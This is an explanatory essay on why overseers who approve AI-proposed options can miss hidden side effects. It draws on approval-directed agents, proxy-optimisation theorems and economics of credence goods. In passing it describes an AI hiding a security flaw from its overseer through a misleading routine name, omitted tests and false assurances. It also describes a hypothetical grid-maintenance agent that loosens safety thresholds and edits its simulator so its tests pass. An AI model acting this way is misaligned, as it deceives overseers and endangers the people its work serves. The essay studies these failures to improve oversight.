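# Novel options proposed by AI whose benefits can be checked but whose side effects cannot

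## The approval setting and what can go unseen in it

Many AI systems propose options, such as actions, plans, designs or code, and an overseer decides whether to approve them. The overseer may be a person, such as a programmer who reads an AI's code before adding it to a product, or another system, such as a second AI that screens the first one's actions.

Approval protects people only as far as the overseer can tell good options from bad ones. When an option is familiar, the overseer knows roughly how similar ones turned out. But an AI can search through far more options than a person could, and some of those it finds will be new. The overseer may be able to confirm that a new option does what the AI said it would, yet have no test, precedent or intuition for its side effects, meaning whatever else it does. Many side effects are harmless and some are welcome. The problem is harmful side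 effects that the overseer's checks miss at the time of approval.

### How an approval-directed agent chooses

The AI generates candidate options, predicts how the overseer would rate each one, and proposes the one with the best predicted rating. The overseer then approves or rejects it. In this setting, "search" means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea behind the middle steps in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, if $A$ is the set of actions Arthur considers and $R(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give action $a$, Arthur picks

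$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[R(a)].$$

In the easiest version to picture, Arthur contains a question-answering system. Arthur asks it how Hugh would rate each action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever it predicts will achieve its goal, whether or not Hugh could see why. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move Hugh would think best, which may be worse. Christiano accepts that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how well Arthur can act, because Arthur does only what looks good to both of them.

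Hugh would want such an assistant mostly because the Hugh in the formula is hypothetical, so the real Hugh can be away while Arthur predicts what he would say. The imagined Hugh can think for longer than any real decision would justify, and can rate billions of tiny steps one at a time. Christiano also lets him have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. When the stakes are high, Christiano suggests that Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even where Arthur already predicts the answer correctly, so that Arthur will also ask when its prediction is wrong. That consultation is the fourth step above, where the real Hugh says yes or no.

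### Visible merit and hidden cost

Suppose a company asks an AI to write a tool that imports documents from the compressed archives, such as ZIP files, that its customers send. The overseer tests the AI's tool on several hundred archives from the company's own records. Every document arrives intact and the tool is faster than the old one, so she approves it.

The tool has a flaw in how it handles file names. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and the name can include a folder path. The importer adds that name to the end of its destination folder's path and writes the file there. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so an attacker can craft an archive containing a file named something like `../../startup/run.sh`. The importer would then write that file outside the destination folder, perhaps over a program that the computer will later run. None of the company's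 own archives contains such a name, so the overseer's test could not have revealed the flaw.

It helps to split the value of an option $a$ into two parts:

$$V(a) = M(a) - C(a).$$

Here $M(a)$ is the visible merit, the part of the value that the overseer can check before approving, with any drawbacks she can see already subtracted. $C(a)$ is the hidden cost. (A full account would add a term for benefits nobody noticed. Those are pleasant surprises and need no safeguard.) If the overseer approves anything whose visible merit reaches some bar $t$, such as the value of the tool she already has, she makes a mistake exactly when

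$$M(a) \ge t > M(a) - C(a),$$

that is, when the option clears the bar by less than its hidden cost. To put invented numbers on it: if the new importer looks worth 100, the old tool is worth 60, and the expected damage from crafted archives is 70, then the company has swapped a tool worth 60 for one worth 30.

An overseer who knows she will miss some costs can subtract a fixed amount from every rating. She will then reject more options, but their order stays the same, so the AI keeps proposing the same favourite. To change which option ranks first, she has to subtract more from some options than from others, and for that she needs a reason to suspect those options in particular. She also cannot assume that the AI's favourite is typical of the candidates, because selecting strongly on $M$ can itself affect the $C$ of the chosen option.

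### When a quality can be checked

Economists had terms for this problem decades before it arose with AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished "search goods", whose qualities a buyer can determine before purchase (the colour of a coat), from "experience goods", whose qualities the buyer learns only by using them (the taste of tinned fish). "Search" here means shopping around, not an AI generating candidates. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence goods", whose qualities the buyer may never learn. Car repair is the stock example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how a customer who has paid for a repair can still worry that the work was unnecessary or never done. *The Economics of Credence Goods* also lists the provision of software, along with medical treatment and taxi rides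 in an unknown city. Buyers of credence goods can tell how satisfied they are, but not whether they got what they needed.

Most things have qualities of more than one kind. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the field, recommends applying Nelson's concepts to the attributes of a good rather than to the good as a whole, and the importer shows why. The company can check its speed and its accuracy on sample archives before approving it. It will find out in December whether the importer copes with the odd formats that customers send that month. It may never find out how the importer behaves on an archive crafted by an attacker. A year without incident could mean that the importer is safe, or that it is vulnerable and no attacker has tried to exploit it. Even after a break-in, the damage may never be traced to an import that ran months before.

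Yet a security engineer could have settled the question in a minute by building an archive with two dots in a file name and watching where the file went. So whether a quality is hidden depends on who is checking, when, and with what tests, as well as on the option. With an untried option, nobody may know which test would reveal a hidden cost.

*Approval directed agents* makes one of Christiano's main claims for his proposal, that it fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes lackadaisical rather than malicious, and people soon notice the mistake unless Hugh has approved of actions that conceal it. That seems right for qualities people learn about through use. If an importer mangles every tenth document, someone will notice within a week. The argument seems much less convincing for the two-dot flaw, which gives people nothing to notice even though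 nobody has concealed anything. Learning through use is also reassuring only when the company can withstand the first bad experience.

### Who knows about the cost

Three quite different situations can lie behind the same hidden cost.

Perhaps nobody knows that a hostile archive could place a file outside the folder. The AI wrote the importer the way file-handling code is usually written, and nothing in its processing concerned hostile archives. If the overseer asked whether this could happen, the AI would sincerely but mistakenly say no.

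Or the AI knows and nobody asks. Here "knows" means only that the right question would draw out the right answer. The overseer asked for a fast importer that gets the documents right, she rated candidates on speed and accuracy, and the subject of attackers never came up. An AI can easily be in this position even when the overseer has access to all the data it learned from. Training adjusts the system over a huge number of examples, and it can pick up regularities that a person looking through the same examples would not find. (Researchers call the task of letting the overseer in on everything the AI knows about an option "informed oversight".)

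Alternatively, the AI may know about the flaw and conceal it by naming the routine `safe_extract`, leaving crafted archives out of the test suite, and assuring the overseer that it has checked the file paths.

Only concealment requires anything like ill will. An AI with no wish to deceive anyone can produce the other two situations, and the problem of novel options with unseen side effects lies mainly in those. The line between silence and concealment is thin, though. Suppose the AI writes several versions of its proposal, some mentioning the flaw and some not, and keeps the version with the highest predicted rating. That version may well be one that leaves out the flaw. No step in this process is meant to deceive the overseer, but she ends up about as badly informed as if the AI had deliberately hidden the flaw.

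Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model a human counterpart in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*. A government agency can improve a regulation by putting in effort, and an overseer sees only some kinds of effort and can only veto. In this model, oversight can raise the quality of regulation, but it also leads the agency to put in too much of the effort the overseer can see and too little of the other kinds. The agency has no incentive to hide anything, so Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson favour reforms to the overseer's side. The result is theoretical, and it assumes the agency knows where it is skimping, which an AI may not. Still, it shows that a veto and a partial view can produce lopsided work even when nobody lies.

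Specifying Christiano's hypothetical overseer better can help when the AI knows about a side effect but stays silent, not when the AI is ignorant of it. Suppose Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give with hindsight, after seeing everything that followed. If Arthur knows about the two-dot flaw, it will predict a low rating and drop the importer, even though no one asked about attackers. If Arthur instead predicts the rating of a Hugh who has only a few hours and no training in security, it will predict a high rating and propose the importer, despite knowing about the flaw. But if Arthur does not know about the flaw, hindsight makes no difference, because Arthur has to predict the rating today, using only what it already foresees.

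The rating scale also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Arthur knows about the danger, but the scale gives it no weight beyond its 1% probability. One of Christiano's remedies is to rate a wrong crossing very badly and penalise excess caution only slightly. If Hugh gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing a sound one, and 0.995 for a needless detour, the detour has an expected rating just above 0.995 and Arthur takes it. His other remedy is to give a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knows to be safe.

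### What "novel" can mean

An option can be new to the overseer reviewing it. The importer is new only in this sense, and only if she has never reviewed code that unpacks archives, because security engineers have known about the two-dot trick for years. In principle, she can easily remedy this by asking someone who has seen the trick before.

An option can also be new to human experience, meaning that nobody has observed what happens after people adopt something like it. Here, "novel" has this meaning unless qualified, and a "familiar" option is one that resembles things whose consequences people have already observed.

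The remaining sense concerns how the option works. A bridge built from ordinary steel beams but longer than any before it is untried, yet engineers understand how beams carry weight and can calculate a good deal in advance. By contrast, an importer might reconstruct the documents with a statistical model of the compressed data instead of unpacking the archive. It would pass the two-dot test because it writes no files under names taken from the archive, but passing would mean little because the test was based on the failures of a different mechanism. This importer might occasionally change a figure in a contract, and an overseer who has only worked with ordinary importers has no particular reason to look for that.

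Over time, an option can stop being novel in one sense while remaining novel in another. After ten years of heavy use, the reconstructing importer would no longer be new to human experience, even if nobody had worked out why it succeeds. An option can also be novel in all of these senses and do no harm.

### Is the AI's idea worse than one's own?

People constantly act on their own untested ideas, and those have unforeseen consequences too, so it is fair to ask what risk an AI adds. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written on AI alignment, pressed Christiano on this in an online forum.

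Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it cannot follow. Christiano answered that some actions have good results that anyone can observe, for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an overseer with this policy could never use them. He also did not think "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear rule, because every action has some consequences people understand and many they do not. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he had described the practical dilemma using the example of an AI that supports its design for a particle accelerator with a physics argument the overseer cannot understand. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

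Dai then suggested that the overseer ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences she had not foreseen, but wouldn't the same happen if she made the decisions alone?

Christiano said no, because people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work. He allowed two exceptions. They might find a great action by chance, or they might find it by running a very powerful search, which is frightening for the same reason the AI is. On this view, what matters is how someone found the idea. An engineer who tries ten thousand random designs and keeps the one that scores best is in much the same position as an overseer looking at an AI's proposal, even though the design is her own.

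Dai was not fully satisfied, and he raised a real difficulty. Christiano had granted that overseers must sometimes reason that similar things have worked before, which falls far short of understanding why they worked. Dai described someone who tries many defences against network attacks and has only an imperfect detector to test them with. One defence happens to make the detector miss an attack that is under way. The person sees a good result and does more of the same. This can happen without any AI, so the difference between one's own ideas and an AI's seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how many candidates someone tried and how well they understand the one that won.

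The reply has a further weakness, which is that someone can understand why an idea works, and so where its visible merit comes from, and still miss a side effect. A programmer who wrote the importer by hand would know exactly why the documents arrive intact, but she could still have forgotten about the two dots, as programmers often do. She would have one advantage over an overseer who has only seen the AI's importer pass its tests. She knows that she attached a name from the archive to a folder path, so if anyone mentions hostile archives, she knows which line to check.

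## How searching for visible merit can raise hidden cost

Suppose the AI writes a thousand document importers and proposes the one that scores best on speed and accuracy. That importer may have more hidden cost than one drawn at random from the thousand, less, or about the same, depending on how visible merit and hidden cost vary together across the candidates. A small model makes this dependence precise.

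### The selection formula

Choose the units so that visible merit $M$ follows a standard normal distribution across the AI's candidates (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Hidden cost $C$ uses the same units, so one unit of it cancels one unit of merit. It has mean $m$, standard deviation $s$ and correlation $r$ with merit. If the two are jointly normal, the expected hidden cost of a candidate with merit $M$ is

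$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid M] = m + rsM.$$

The AI selects on merit alone, so the winner's expected hidden cost is the same as for any other candidate with that much merit. Write $E(n)$ for the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. The best of $n$ candidates then has an expected hidden cost of

$$m + rs\,E(n),$$

and its expected value, merit minus hidden cost, is

$$(1 - rs)\,E(n) - m.$$

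The product $rs$ is the average rise in hidden cost for each extra unit of merit. More search improves the expected result if $rs$ is below 1 and worsens it if $rs$ is above 1, because hidden cost then rises faster than merit on average.

The two cases below have the same correlation, $r = 0.3$. For simplicity, $m$ is zero, so a candidate drawn at random has an expected value of zero.

| Candidates | Winner's merit, $E(n)$ | Hidden cost if $s = 1$ | Net value if $s = 1$ | Hidden cost if $s = 4$ | Net value if $s = 4$ |
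|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.85 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 | 3.89 | −0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 3.40 | 5.83 | −0.97 |

Hidden cost rises with search in both cases. The extra merit outweighs this rise when $s = 1$ but not when $s = 4$. A spread of 4 means candidates differ four times as much in hidden cost as in visible merit, which could easily happen when the overseer can check only minor things. For example, two importers might differ by a few seconds in speed, while one of them lets an attacker take over the server.

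If $r = 0$, the winner's expected hidden cost is $m$ however many candidates the AI tries. If $r$ is negative, search lowers it.

These figures are averages, and individual outcomes vary widely. When $s = 4$, the winner of a search over a million candidates still has a positive net value about 40% of the time. An overseer who followed up five or ten approvals would have little chance of noticing that the search was doing harm.

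The formula also treats candidates as independent draws, so $E(1{,}000{,}000)$ greatly overstates the selection from a million slight variations on one design. Even with independent draws, $E(n)$ grows slowly, roughly tripling as the number of candidates rises from ten to a million.

### What heavier tails change

Many quantities take extreme values far more often than they would under a normal distribution. If only hidden cost does this, and its expected value still rises linearly with merit, the formula still gives the right averages. But rare disasters may account for most of the average hidden cost, so hundreds of approved options could turn out well before one does enough harm to cancel their gains.

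If visible merit has the heavier tail, search finds options with much higher visible merit. One example is a Pareto distribution, a standard model for incomes, in which doubling a high threshold makes values above it eight times rarer. When the distribution is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is about 1.7 for ten draws, 14 for a thousand and 155 for a million. Any benefit or harm that search produced under the normal distribution therefore becomes far larger.

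Heavy tails can also turn a helpful search into a harmful one. Suppose merit has two independent sources, honest improvements and shortcuts, and each unit of merit from a shortcut carries 3 units of hidden cost. Shortcuts account for 10% of the variance in merit. If both sources are normally distributed, shortcuts supply on average 10% of the winning candidate's merit, however extreme that candidate is. Hidden cost then rises by 0.3 units per unit of merit, and search is beneficial overall. If shortcuts instead have a Pareto tail while honest improvements remain normal, a huge shortcut is far more likely than a huge honest improvement among extreme candidates. Nearly all of the winner's merit then comes from a shortcut, and hidden cost approaches 3 units per unit of merit. An overseer who estimated the relationship across ordinary candidates would find the same average slope, 0.3, in both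 cases.

So the assumption that $r$ is fixed may not hold. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the general point that optimising for a proxy (a stand-in for what people actually want) can weaken or break the correlation that made the proxy useful, especially as the optimisation gets stronger.

### Why merit and hidden cost might rise together

One reason is that measured and unmeasured qualities compete for the same resources. Checking where each file will be written takes an importer a little time. If the overseer scores importers on speed and nobody tests hostile archives, leaving out the check improves the score. The improvement may be tiny, but it could decide which of a thousand otherwise similar importers wins.

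Searching for visible merit can also favor shortcuts with hidden side effects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of shutdowns but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then changes the simulator so that the code keeps passing its tests.

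Some constraints are never written down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI to drafting a contract, because in both cases some of what people intend is left out when they turn it into terms that can be put into effect. Search makes these omissions matter more. Dropping a constraint can never lower the best available score, because every option that was allowed before is still allowed. If dropping it raises the best score, the new top-scoring option must violate the constraint.

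None of this guarantees that hidden cost rises with visible merit, because care can improve everything at once. A programmer who thinks hard about how archives work, for example, may write an importer that is both faster and safer. We have to find out case by case which effect is stronger and whether hidden cost grows with novelty.

### When an AI optimises an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how limited resources affect the outcome when an AI keeps optimising. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each of them. Once the resource limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The person gives the AI a proxy that counts only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The AI then moves the world through feasible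 states until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the case where the world settles at some final state $s^*$. Every omitted attribute is then at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted attribute were above its floor at $s^*$, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on the proxy, so $s^*$ could not have been the highest-scoring state.

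In the approval setting, the counted attributes are the visible merit and the losses in omitted attributes are the hidden cost.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls.

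An invented example shows why. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and every floor is zero, so the total is 16. At first the system loses only about a seventh of a unit of diversity and well-being for each unit of revenue and engagement it gains, so the total rises. It peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5, where the exchange is one for one. If the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two are at 1, it loses seven units of diversity and well-being for each further unit it gains. It stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

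In the selection formula, each extra unit of visible merit added a fixed expected amount of hidden cost, $rs$. In this model that amount grows as the AI optimises, and once it passes 1, further optimisation adds more hidden cost than visible merit. A designer who watched only the early stages would think the proxy worked very well.

### Where the result fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually drives utility to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem requires a condition called compactness, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable.

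The philosopher Sven Neth examines these conditions. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

If the proxy counts only happiness, the AI ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. For someone who started at $(3, 3)$, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. For someone who started at $(2, 2)$, it rises from 4 to 4.25 even though the AI destroyed all the beauty in their world, because beauty could fall only 2 units before reaching its floor. The example satisfies compactness from either starting point, so compactness alone does not determine whether the proxy does harm.

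Compactness is also too demanding in another way, Neth argues. It rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, but a proxy can do harm even when utility has a minimum. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. This condition correctly holds at $(3, 3)$ and fails at $(2, 2)$. It seems more useful than compactness because an overseer can ask whether any gain in speed could make up for the complete loss of a particular omitted quality, such as security.

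Two of the model's other assumptions matter for the approval setting. The model assumes that raising an omitted attribute always uses up resources, so it leaves out cases where more care improves every attribute at once. Neth also stresses that the theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so an AI that tries only ten designs may stop while the trades are still good.

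### Objectives that leave nothing out

Giving the AI a proxy that includes everything people value may not solve the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider an AI whose objective rises with every attribute people value but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In a bounded world, some objective of this kind leads to human value of $\eta$ or less exactly when people value some point on the frontier at $\eta$ or less.

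Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. So an overseer may see every quality that matters and still approve a bad option if the overall rating weighs those qualities badly.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI whose values match people's almost everywhere. In a model with a continuous range of possible states, they let the two sets of values differ noticeably on only a very small share of states. However small that share, some objective meets this condition and still leads to the worst possible state. To construct one, they make minor changes to the human values and add a thin spike at the state people like least, so that the AI rates that state highest.

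Because of the spike, a rating can pass every random check and still be a poor guide for search. Suppose the overseer's rating is badly wrong for one option in a million, and that option gets the highest rating. Spot checks on a thousand random options have a 0.1% chance of finding the error. An AI that generates a million random options has a 63% chance of including at least one such option, in which case it will propose one.

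Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They say the spiked objective is not particularly natural, and that estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the objectives an AI might learn. They think the results favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

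### Paying for measurable work

Economists had found a similar problem in how employers pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

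Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse the case where an employer can measure one task and not another. Let $B_1$ be the benefit of a little more measured teaching and $B_2$ the benefit of a little more unmeasured teaching. Let $k$ be the amount of unmeasured teaching that a teacher drops for each extra unit of measured teaching. If the employer measures the first task without error, their formula for the best bonus per unit simplifies to

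$$B_1 - kB_2.$$

Like $1 - rs$ in the selection formula, this subtracts the accompanying loss from the visible gain. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete for the teacher's effort, which makes $k$ positive, and larger if doing one makes the other easier, which makes $k$ negative. When $kB_2$ exceeds $B_1$, the formula gives a negative bonus, which penalises useful work.

They also show that the best bonus can be zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the homeowner does best to offer none.

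The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect. A fixed wage works because the contractor is willing to do some careful work without a bonus. In a search, the equivalent of paying no bonus is picking a candidate at random, which is safe only if typical candidates are already good.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that an agent divides limited resources among many dimensions of quality and that its evaluation covers only some of them. The agent then puts too little into those left out. Wang and Huang add that giving an agent more tools makes full coverage harder, because tools can interact. With $T$ tools, they take the number of dimensions to be at least

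$$T + \alpha\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact in a way that matters. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who could check five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

That is a good reason to expect more unchecked qualities in agents with many tools, but it doesn't show how much harm those qualities do. A single precaution, such as running the agent where it cannot reach important files, might also deal with hundreds of interactions at once.

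In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the imbalance to grow because computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an AI do something, while human time limits how much people can verify. In the selection formula, this means that raising $n$ gets less expensive much faster than the overseer's checks improve.

### The optimizer's curse

Search also leads to a more ordinary disappointment. Suppose three investments are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so the investment that looks best will be worth, on average, about 0.85 less than its estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

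This is the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler described in a 2006 paper. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of that paper's simulation results but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart. They recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate, which in simple cases means moving it towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand.

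The curse applies to merit the overseer has overrated, not to costs the rating leaves out. If the AI picks the fastest of a thousand importers on a few hundred sample archives, part of the winner's lead is probably luck. Testing the winner on a fresh set of ordinary archives will reveal this, but it would not reveal the two-dot flaw, which the first test also missed.

The selection formula also shows how hidden cost differs from measurement error. Suppose measured merit is true merit plus an independent error, and the error accounts for a fraction $v$ of the variance. If both parts are normal, the winner's expected true merit is $(1 - v)E(n)$. Because the error is part of measured merit, $v$ can never exceed 1, so more search still improves the expected result, though by less than it appears to. Hidden cost isn't part of what the overseer measures, so $rs$ has no such limit and can exceed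 1. Correcting the ratings for measurement error would not prevent this.

### When more search is harmless

On average, more search is safe as long as each extra unit of visible merit brings less than one unit of extra hidden cost. This must hold among the extreme candidates the search will reach, not just among ordinary ones. It is easier to believe when unchecked qualities tend to improve along with the checked ones, or are protected by something other than the overseer's rating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does.

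Small changes are safer too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for an AI that doesn't waste resources, one that reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gains in counted ones require. If the proxy counts the attributes where a small increase would currently do the most good, then any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The recommender starts in that position, with little revenue or engagement and plenty of diversity and well-being. The guarantee holds only near the starting point, so someone has to revise the proxy or stop the AI as conditions change.

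Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best policy available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want. Under mild conditions, the agent can improve on that policy by optimising some proxy gently enough, even if the proxy contains very little information about people's preferences. An overseer can't learn from this result which proxy to use or how gently the agent must optimise it.

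The overseer's approval bar also matters, even when merit and hidden cost are unrelated ($r = 0$). Suppose the company's old tool is worth 2, new candidates have an average hidden cost of 3, and the overseer approves anything whose visible merit is at least 2. A single random candidate clears that bar about 2% of the time, the best of ten about 21% of the time, and the best of a thousand almost always. The best of a thousand has an average merit of 3.24 and an average net value of 0.24, so the company replaces its old tool with one worth much less. More search doesn't raise the hidden cost of any given candidate, but it makes the company far more likely to adopt a candidate and incur its hidden cost. An overseer who knew the average hidden cost could prevent this by raising the bar to 5.

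## Why an overseer misses unfamiliar costs

The overseer would need to know the average hidden cost to tell that the bar belongs at 5, and she could learn that average only by finding costs her checks had missed. Few overseers have a record of such costs. They rely on tests, checklists and their own judgement, all of which work worse on unfamiliar kinds of cost.

### Tests record past failures

Programmers often write a test because something broke, or because they heard it broke elsewhere. Attackers have used the two-dot trick, so a checklist for archive importers includes it. But the checklist probably has no entry for the altered contract figures that the reconstructing importer might produce.

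Testing more ordinary archives doesn't help the overseer estimate the failure rate on archives crafted by an attacker. If 300 ordinary archives all import correctly, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on ordinary archives is below about 1%. If 3,000 do, the limit falls to about 0.1%, but it still applies only to ordinary archives.

People can also anticipate failures by reasoning about how something works, as engineers do when they design a longer bridge. This is hard with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because developers design agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it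 passed its unit tests, small automatic tests of a program's parts.

### Options the overseer cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) models an observer by what it can tell apart. A function $P$ maps each situation $s$ to the observer's percept $P(s)$, which is everything the observer registers about $s$. If $P(s_1) = P(s_2)$, the observer cannot tell the two situations apart, and they belong to the same "cell". The cells together form the observer's partition, like a grid drawn over all possible situations. The observer knows which square it is in, but not where in that square.

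Mahran's basic lemma is that any judgement an observer computes from its percepts is the same throughout a cell. If the judgement is $f(s) = g(P(s))$ for some rule $g$, then

$$P(s_1) = P(s_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad f(s_1) = f(s_2).$$

The proof is a single substitution. Suppose $s_1$ is a safe importer, $s_2$ is an importer with the two-dot flaw, and the overseer registers only their speed and accuracy on ordinary archives. If both importers score the same on these, she has to approve both or reject both, and either way she is wrong about one. Thinking harder about the results changes $g$ but not $P$, so she would still give both importers the same verdict.

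She can't discover the problem by examining her own percepts either. If she asks herself whether she is missing something about the importer, she has to answer from those percepts, so she gives the same answer for $s_1$ as for $s_2$. She also can't distinguish seeing $s_1$ and then $s_2$ from seeing the same importer twice.

This result covers only situations that the observer sees separately. Seeing both at once is a third situation with its own percept, and the observer may notice a difference then. For example, the overseer might register only that the code looks tidy when she reads each program alone. If she sees the two side by side, she might notice that one has a few extra lines dealing with file paths and ask what they are for.

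She can also bring in someone else. Two observers together can distinguish a pair of situations if at least one of them can, so their combined partition is like one grid laid over the other. Mahran proves that an extra observer adds something exactly when it separates a pair that all the existing observers merge. In this invented example, three reviewers check four importers:

| Importer | Overseer, on ordinary archives | Security tester, on a hostile archive | Clerk, comparing every figure in a year's contracts |
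|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two-dot flaw | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rarely changes a figure | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Both flaws | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Together, the tester and the clerk can tell all four apart, though neither could alone. Ten more reviewers with ordinary archives would add nothing. An AI critic might not help either, if it confuses the same pairs that the overseer does.

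The model leaves out memory, since an observer in it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Real overseers remember past surprises, so they may rightly suspect that they are missing something even when they can't tell what. Mahran also stresses that overseers must be able to tell two situations apart to judge them correctly, but that this ability isn't enough. For example, a reviewer might see the line that joins a file name to a folder path and not realise what an attacker could do with it.

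### Why a warning has to be credible

Sometimes the AI can tell apart two situations that the overseer cannot, and it could warn her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines when such a warning works. In Tong's game, the AI and the human share a goal, so the AI has no motive to deceive.

A warehouse operator with no background in robotics supervises a robot that picks items from shelves. The robot proposes a fast, long-reaching grasp for an item on a top shelf. The robot's cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket, but the operator can't read the sensor data.

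| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the rack is sound | Probability if it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Item drops, with a minor spill | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick, with instability later | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30% faster pick, no incident | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

The grasp is therefore worth +430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is hazardous. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so her expected payoff is

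$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = 301 - 252 = +49.$$

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she lets it go ahead. More generally, if she puts the probability of a hazard at $q$, she should intervene only when $430(1-q) - 840q$ is negative, which happens when

$$q > \frac{430}{1270} \approx 0.34.$$

Her decision is reasonable given what she knows. The trouble is that the robot knows more, and this time the stack will probably fall.

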